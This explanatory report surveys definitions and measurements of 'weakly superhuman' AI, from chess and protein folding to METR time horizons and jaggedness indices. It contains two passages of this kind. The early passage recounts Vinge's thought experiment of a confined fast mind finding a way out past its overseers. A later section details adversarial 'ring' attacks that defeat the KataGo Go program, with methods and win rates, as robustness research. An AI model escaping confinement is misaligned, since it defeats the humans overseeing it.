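# Weakly superhuman AI systems: what they are and whether they lead to general AI

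## What does "weakly superhuman" mean?

A weakly superhuman AI system outperforms humans at some tasks but not at most. A modern chess program fits this description because no grandmaster can beat it, but it can do nothing except play chess. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fit it too. It may solve mathematical problems that professional mathematicians cannot, and still be worse than an ordinary adult at remembering what a colleague told it last month.

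The chess program is a specialised system, meaning its developers built it for one task or a small family of tasks. The language model is a general model, meaning a single trained model that attempts a wide range of tasks, such as translation, programming and conversation, however well it does them. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) must also be at least as good as a typical human at most cognitive tasks, which are tasks that need no body. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superhuman at virtually all tasks of human interest. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best humans under stated conditions of time, tools and number of attempts.

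The trouble is with "weakly". A system might surpass people only in speed, only in some places, or only by a little, and the word suits all of these. (The forecasting site Metaculus also runs a question on "weakly general AI", which is a different idea again.)

### Speed, breadth and margin

The expression comes from *Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. "Strong superhumanity"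 would be more than a faster human-equivalent mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what.

He argues for the difference with one question: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At the prisoner's ratio of a million to one, a thousand dog-years would pass in less than nine hours of outside time, and the mind would still be a dog's. Extra time lets a mind do more of what it can already do, but does not necessarily extend its limits.

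One reply to Vinge is that people, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions, so a person with a pencil could carry out any computer program by hand and eventually reach every result a computer can reach. But this could take unlimited time and paper, and somebody would have to supply the right program. Vinge's argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that speed alone may add no insight, and that how much it adds depends on the mind that speeds up.

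Vinge's weakly superhuman entity has the whole range of a human mind, and today it would be called a fast AGI. This report uses "weakly" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that a system is superhuman at only a narrow range of tasks. A chess engine is weakly superhuman in this sense but not in Vinge's. Answering quickly doesn't make a system superhuman at a task unless speed is part of doing the task well.

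The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew a finer distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system "across many very general domains", as Leo and Pablo write in *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

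The guide compares the three forms to baking, where one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The forms also suit different work. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom calls this a difference in "direct reach". He thinks the "indirect reach" of the three forms is the same, because each could eventually produce the others.

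Bostrom's forms of superintelligence are ways for a broad intellect to exceed the human one, so none of them describes a system that beats people only at chess. Quality superintelligence comes closest. According to the guide's summary, such a mind need not be better or faster than humans at the things humans can do, so it could in principle have some abilities beyond any person's and others that are ordinary.

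"Weakly" can also mean "only just". In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the share of points each will win. *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at 1500 and the best human at 2837. It estimates Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about 2850, and the best current programs at 3700. Under the standard Elo formula, these ratings give Deep Blue an expected score of 52 per cent against the best human, and the best current programs more than 99 per cent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly gives a chess system an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent against the strongest human player of all time.

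Deep Blue was weakly superhuman in margin, and its successors are overwhelmingly so. Some writers would not call Deep Blue superhuman at all. *Relative ability*, for example, reserves the word for an AI that always wins. Deep Blue and its successors have the same breadth, because they all play only chess. Margin and breadth vary independently, so a system that slightly outperformed the best humans at nine tasks in ten would be weak in margin and very strong in breadth.

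The term closest to the breadth sense is "narrowly superhuman", which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 for models that are, or could be, superhuman at a particular task. She wanted researchers to use these models to practise alignment, which means getting an AI system to use its full abilities in the way people want. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the year before. It had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but users could not reliably get that advice out of it.

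Cotra's standard for "narrowly superhuman" was that a model could outperform some large and relevant group of people, such as online crowd workers, though not necessarily the best humans. An ability could count even if nobody had yet drawn it out of the model. A reader objected that by this standard GPT-3 looked narrowly superhuman at mechanics, chemistry, politics and almost anything else that language describes well, which is too wide a range to call narrow. Cotra agreed that the framing was awkward. She replied that for each task the model does better than some group of people but worse than another, such as doctors in the case of medicine.

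She kept "superhuman" because the work felt like practice for later systems when the model was better than its overseers. She avoided "superhuman AI" on its own because people would say that no such thing existed. She also considered "partially superhuman", but recorded only that she chose "narrowly" and would welcome a better term. "Partially" would arguably have met the objection, since it fits both a chess engine and a general model that is superhuman at scattered tasks.

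### Performance against generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates AI systems on two scales, performance and generality, because a single scale can't cover both a chess engine and a chatbot. Performance is how a system compares with humans at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks at which the system reaches a given level of performance. The paper sets the performance levels by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

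| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human workers behind a software interface |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
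| 4: Virtuoso | at least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none (this cell is ASI) |

The chess engine Stockfish is a Level 5 narrow system, as is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Deep Blue is one level lower, which fits its small margin over the best humans, although "Levels of AGI" describes all the placements as approximate.

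Morris and colleagues place the language models of 2023 on the grid twice. They rate the models as Level 2 narrow systems for short essays and simple coding. As general systems, the same models rank as "Emerging AGI" because they reached only Level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues made this judgement in September 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since.

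Weakly superhuman systems do not occupy a single cell of this grid. Stockfish is easy to place, but a general model that beats every human at a few tasks and does the rest passably is not, because its overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, which hides its best results. Morris and colleagues therefore recommended that developers publish the whole mixture of levels for each model, in effect a task profile that lists its performance relative to humans on each task. A profile that is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others is uneven, or "jagged" in much of the literature. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI in general to have this kind of profile. They argue against placing intelligence on a single scale, and call a mixture of superhuman and subhuman capacities "strange intelligence".

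The horizontal axis is the cruder of the two because it has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that generality is not binary. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the two columns with five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. The graded version suits the subject better, since whether a weakly superhuman system leads to AGI is a question about the degrees between narrow and general.

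Morris and colleagues also leave open what share of tasks a system must do well to count as general. Their levels require a given performance on "most" tasks. In testing, they expect the required share to be "very high", though probably short of 100 per cent, because individual people are inconsistent across tasks too. A system could spend years between a bare majority and a very high percentage. Morris and colleagues do insist on certain tasks, chiefly learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and a long list of superhuman scores elsewhere would not make up for failing those.

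### One number for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs no list of human tasks. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, a task in the broadest sense, which responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with each extra bit, so a task whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's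 gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Simple tasks therefore dominate the sum, although it includes infinitely many tasks.

A chess engine scores badly on this measure because even perfect play in one environment adds no more than that environment's small weight, however far the engine outplays humans. The formula does not refer to humans, so it contains no threshold at which a system becomes superhuman. One can only compare a machine's score with a person's, and nobody can compute either exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) reaches a speculative conclusion that it calls "controversial". It suggests that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human on average performance across all possible problems, since machines could translate between hundreds of languages and win most games.

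Google DeepMind's most recent definitions use the measure as a backdrop. Legg and Hutter are among the authors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, do not calculate any scores. They take from the formula the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and ASI are two regions some distance apart, and then describe the regions in words:

- An AGI performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent AGI" of the earlier grid.
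- An ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. The definition excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo, each superhuman in a single domain.

The bar for ASI is higher than the word "superhuman" suggests, because the comparison is with organisations rather than individuals. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build an ASI and have it do the work.

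In describing AGI, they write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and so the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". If that is right, AGI and weakly superhuman AI overlap. A system that beats the best humans at a third of all tasks and matches the typical human at the others would satisfy both definitions. To become AGI, a weakly superhuman system would then only need to reach an ordinary human level at the tasks it does worst.

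### Five tasks, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as weakly superhuman can depend on the arithmetic used to combine its scores. Suppose a system scores 3, 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on five tasks, where 1 is the score of the best human at each task.

| Way of combining the scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.24 |
| Mean, with every score above 1 cut to 1 | 0.74 |
| Median | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 |
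| Tasks above human level | 2 of 5 |

The system's rating depends on how we summarize its results on the five tasks. It is superhuman by the mean, slightly below human level by the median, and far below it by the minimum. If we count tasks instead, it is weakly superhuman, because it outperforms humans on two of the five, which is some but not most.

The methods differ in whether they let strengths offset weaknesses. The plain mean lets the 3 in the first task offset the 0.2 in the last. Capping scores at human level prevents this, because performance above that level no longer counts. The median is the level the system reaches on at least three of the five tasks, so requiring a given level on "most" tasks, as the "Levels of AGI" grid does, amounts here to taking the median. Weighting tasks by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, can raise or lower the result. If each task takes one bit more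 to describe than the one before, the weighted mean is about 2.1 when the system's best task is the simplest and about 0.57 when its worst task is the simplest.

Published proposals disagree in this way. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare a model with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and combine the results into one percentage. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57 per cent. They stress that abilities are uneven across domains, strong in knowledge and very weak in long-term memory storage. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the minimum instead. An agent's score in each family of tasks is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it must clear the threshold in every family to reach a level. A system with a single deep gap can therefore score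 above 50 per cent on the combined measure but fail to reach even a low level under the minimum rule.

The meaning of "3 times the human level" also depends on the unit of measurement. In chess, the best engine's rating is 1.3 times that of the best human, but the odds implied by the same two ratings are about 140 to 1. A mean across tasks therefore depends on the units chosen, while the count of superhuman tasks does not, because the engine is above the best human in either unit. This is a good reason to define weakly superhuman systems by a count.

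Counting has its own weakness, because somebody must decide what counts as one task. If the first task in the example is chess, a tester could split it into classical chess, rapid chess, blitz and endgame studies, each with a score of 3. The system would then beat the best humans at five of eight tasks, and its median score would rise from 0.9 to 2.25. It would no longer be weakly superhuman, even though the system itself had not changed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success often chooses the set.

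Morris and colleagues hoped to limit such choices with a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks that a system's designers did not foresee. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, starts from a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, on the grounds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Both approaches make the list of tasks harder to rig, but neither provides a natural unit for counting tasks, so calling a system superhuman at "most" tasks means little without the list.

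### Is human intelligence general?

Every list so far takes its tasks from human life, and some researchers think that is the basic mistake. In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder, a news site, reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

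LeCun and three co-authors then set out the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They hold that evolution shaped people for the tasks needed to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, yet chess proved much easier for machines. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. He is superb compared with other humans but poor compared with a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They argue that calling him good at chess without qualification assumes a human standard. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

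They also argue from limited resources. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no single learning algorithm does best on every problem, so they expect a system that spreads finite capacity over all conceivable tasks to do worse at each one than a system that specializes in it. In their example, the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, not by its score on a fixed list of tasks.

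Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that generality depends on what an architecture can learn in principle. In his view, brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that the chess example instead supports the case for human generality, because people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

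Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it is equally true of any machine anyone could build. The argument therefore shows that nothing is universal, which Hassabis had not disputed, and doesn't settle whether some systems are much broader than others. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a different approach, which takes humans as the paradigm of general intelligence and holds that a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic. On that view, "general" means about as broad as a person, and the charge of circularity is much weaker.

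Their alternative also measures AI against humans. It requires superiority at any task humans can do, which is a broader demand than most definitions of AGI make, and it admits tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which it does not define. Their emphasis on learning is better founded. A task profile records what a system can do on the day of the test, and two systems with identical profiles may differ greatly in how fast their low scores would rise. People on Hassabis's side of the dispute also care about learning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

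## Which AI systems beat humans at some tasks today, and how is that judged?

Testers applying the definition of "superhuman at a task" still have to choose, among other things, which people the system competes with and how much each side may spend. The same system can count as superhuman under some choices but not others.

CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison. Few people are radiologists, so it was better at this task than about 99 per cent of humanity. But the fourth radiologist beat it, so it had not surpassed the best humans. Four people are also too few to tell how it would rank among all radiologists.

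Whether an AI system beats humans can depend on cost as much as on which people it is compared with. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Online workers averaged about 64 per cent. However, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before settling on an answer, which cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle, some 600 times the $5 or so it would cost to pay a person. If the test had limited spending to a modest budget, the workers would have scored higher than o3.

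Tools are harder to equalise between AI models and people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with unaided people, but notes that in practice both have calculators, search engines and programs that write code, and that these tools could change the results substantially.

The Arbital scale, from a wiki on AI alignment, grades a system's ability within one domain relative to people. Most of its examples come from computer chess.

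| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that its human operators cannot | chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, with an occasional surprising move | chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | wins some and loses some | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptionally able people | chess programs just before 1996 |
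| Superhuman | always wins | chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer improves its play | chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | far above people, or wins in ways they do not understand | first signs in Go programs in 2017 |
| Optimal | plays perfectly | checkers programs in 2007 |

The "efficient" grade is the least familiar, and chess is an example. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a chess program could still beat the program playing by itself. By about 2016 those teams had started to lose, because the human partner could no longer improve on the program's play.

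A system doesn't have to pass through the grades in this order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game isn't superhuman. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it usually astonishes masters but sometimes makes a move that any master can see is wrong.

### Three specialised systems and their opponents

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and AlphaFold are among the best-known systems called superhuman, but only Deep Blue got that label by playing a person. Kasparov was a good choice of opponent, but Deep Blue beat him by only 3½ points to 2½, and six games are a small sample.

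DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for chess, shogi and Go. In chess results that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against another program, Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. No human took part, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess relies on its having beaten a program that was already far stronger than any person.

AlphaFold was judged against laboratory measurements. Every two years, research groups enter a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, which laboratories have already worked out but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100, far higher than the other entrants' scores. There was no human score for comparison, so AlphaFold is superhuman mainly in the sense that unaided people can't work out a protein's folded shape from a long amino acid sequence at all.

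### A superhuman Go program with a weak spot

AlphaZero's chain of comparisons relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. This assumption can fail badly in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

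KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but they could not inspect or alter its weights. When the adversary looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

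Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

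The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training budget. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It also worked against the unrepaired program, even when KataGo searched deeply.

| KataGo's search per move (positions examined) | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
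| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, and searching ten million would take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. During a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

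The adversary is bad at Go, but it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, professionals easily beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single rating per player cannot represent this circle. KataGo's rating describes how well it does against opponents who play ordinary Go.

People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. Without further training, the adversary itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against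 ELF OpenGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different version of the attack, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

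In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was to train KataGo for longer on ring positions. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained against each one. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which judges a position by building up from small patches of the board. They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

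| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a separate weakness, in which a late-2023 version of KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and so lost the game. That attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but much less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

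The defences had some effect. An attacker trained with less compute, from an earlier starting point against the nine-round KataGo, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against a known, unchanging attack also worked well and took little compute. But the defended programs could not withstand an attacker that adapted to them. Human players, by contrast, find every variant of the ring about equally easy to handle, and the defence is easy to explain to a beginner.

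Average and worst-case performance can therefore differ greatly. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo was far above human level on average but failed that test. Whether it counts as superhuman depends on whether the stated conditions include opponents who look for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that it was superhuman by a wide margin and had learned in a game where opponents constantly probe for mistakes.

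### How often must it succeed?

Users of a general model can come across a weak spot by accident, whereas an opponent at Go has to find one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. A small change in wording or format can be enough to cause the error. Whether such a model counts as better than humans at a task depends on the success rate the tester requires.

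METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds the success rate into its best-known measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Testers first time human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80. Such a curve can have the form

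$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives

$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the slope $\beta$ were 1, its 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of that, about 34 minutes, and its 99 per cent horizon would be under a minute and a half. The true slope will differ, but the example shows why METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon. METR would need many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

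On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent success rate therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task. Allowing more attempts helps only on the mixed third, and only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

METR's human experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often finish sooner. A two-hour horizon refers to the time the expert needs, and the model is typically several times faster when it succeeds.

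By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably, and METR warned against relying on any measurement above 16 hours. It published new results in November, and the new test includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

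Results from everyday work are less impressive. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam thinks this is partly because tests marked by computer have to use well-defined tasks, and much real work isn't well defined. METR likewise calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work.

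### What general models do well and badly

METR's horizons for software are a poor guide to AI abilities in other domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) starts from the premise that these abilities vary greatly between kinds of task, and estimates horizons in domains such as self-driving and operating a computer's interface. These horizons also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could handle day-long tasks in one field and fail at tasks of a few minutes in another.

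The word "jagged" for this pattern comes from the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which Dell'Acqua and colleagues used in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. People could not easily tell which tasks AI would help with, because the tasks that seemed hard to them were not always the ones the AI did badly.

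Some of the strongest AI results are now in mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the set. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, declared it saturated. Mathematicians wrote the problems, so each one presumably had somebody who could solve it, but probably no single person could have solved nearly all of them.

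ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary human learning, using interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations, manages its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and at 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

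METR's November test also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Both tasks are marked by human opinion, so the results are less certain than a mathematics score, but strict marking is unlikely to explain why none of the evaluations was useful.

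Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a much looser kind of test in November 2026. In his newsletter One Useful Thing he describes what happened when he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of large jobs with little guidance:

- It turned a small keyboard into a games console from a single request. It worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick by reading the code of two existing apps, and wrote six games.
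- Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects, based on the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced it over a semester.
- It rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish.
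- It wrote an economics paper which estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17 per cent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He judged it better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It also ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI. By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are now mainly in taste and judgement, rather than simple mistakes or invented facts. The model had not noticed that the course was dull, though it could fix it in minutes once he complained.

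These are Mollick's own impressions, without a comparison group or blind marking, and he stopped the business before finding out whether the model could run it. He compares the quality of the work to that of good students, which is well short of the best humans, but no person could match the speed. The paper took less than an hour of his attention, and he thinks it would otherwise have taken months. This is close to Vinge's sense of "weakly superhuman", which is ordinary work done extremely fast, except that somebody still has to check the work, and no human had fully checked the paper.

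### Measuring the unevenness

*A Definition of AGI* bases its percentages on scores for ten abilities, which show the unevenness in detail. It scores each ability out of 10, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
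| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The improvement was also uneven. Reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, but three abilities did not improve. The most serious gap is in storing long-term memories, such as a user's corrections or the events of last week. A person without this ability could not hold most jobs, however well they did on the other tests.

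The table also cannot show where a model is superhuman, because scores stop at full marks. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics whether it equals an educated adult or far exceeds one. There is some doubt about the lower scores too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted. That could matter for a system like Fable 5.2, which fixed its course only after Mollick told it what was wrong.

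Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose lead author also led the "Levels of AGI" paper, propose a measure that keeps the high points. They convert each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average at that task:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score at task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of human scores. They cut off values beyond a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all $N$ tasks:

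$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

A model scores 0 on the index if it is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it. People are also better at some tasks than others, but because the baseline is the human average on each task, the index measures how far a model's pattern of strengths differs from the usual human pattern.

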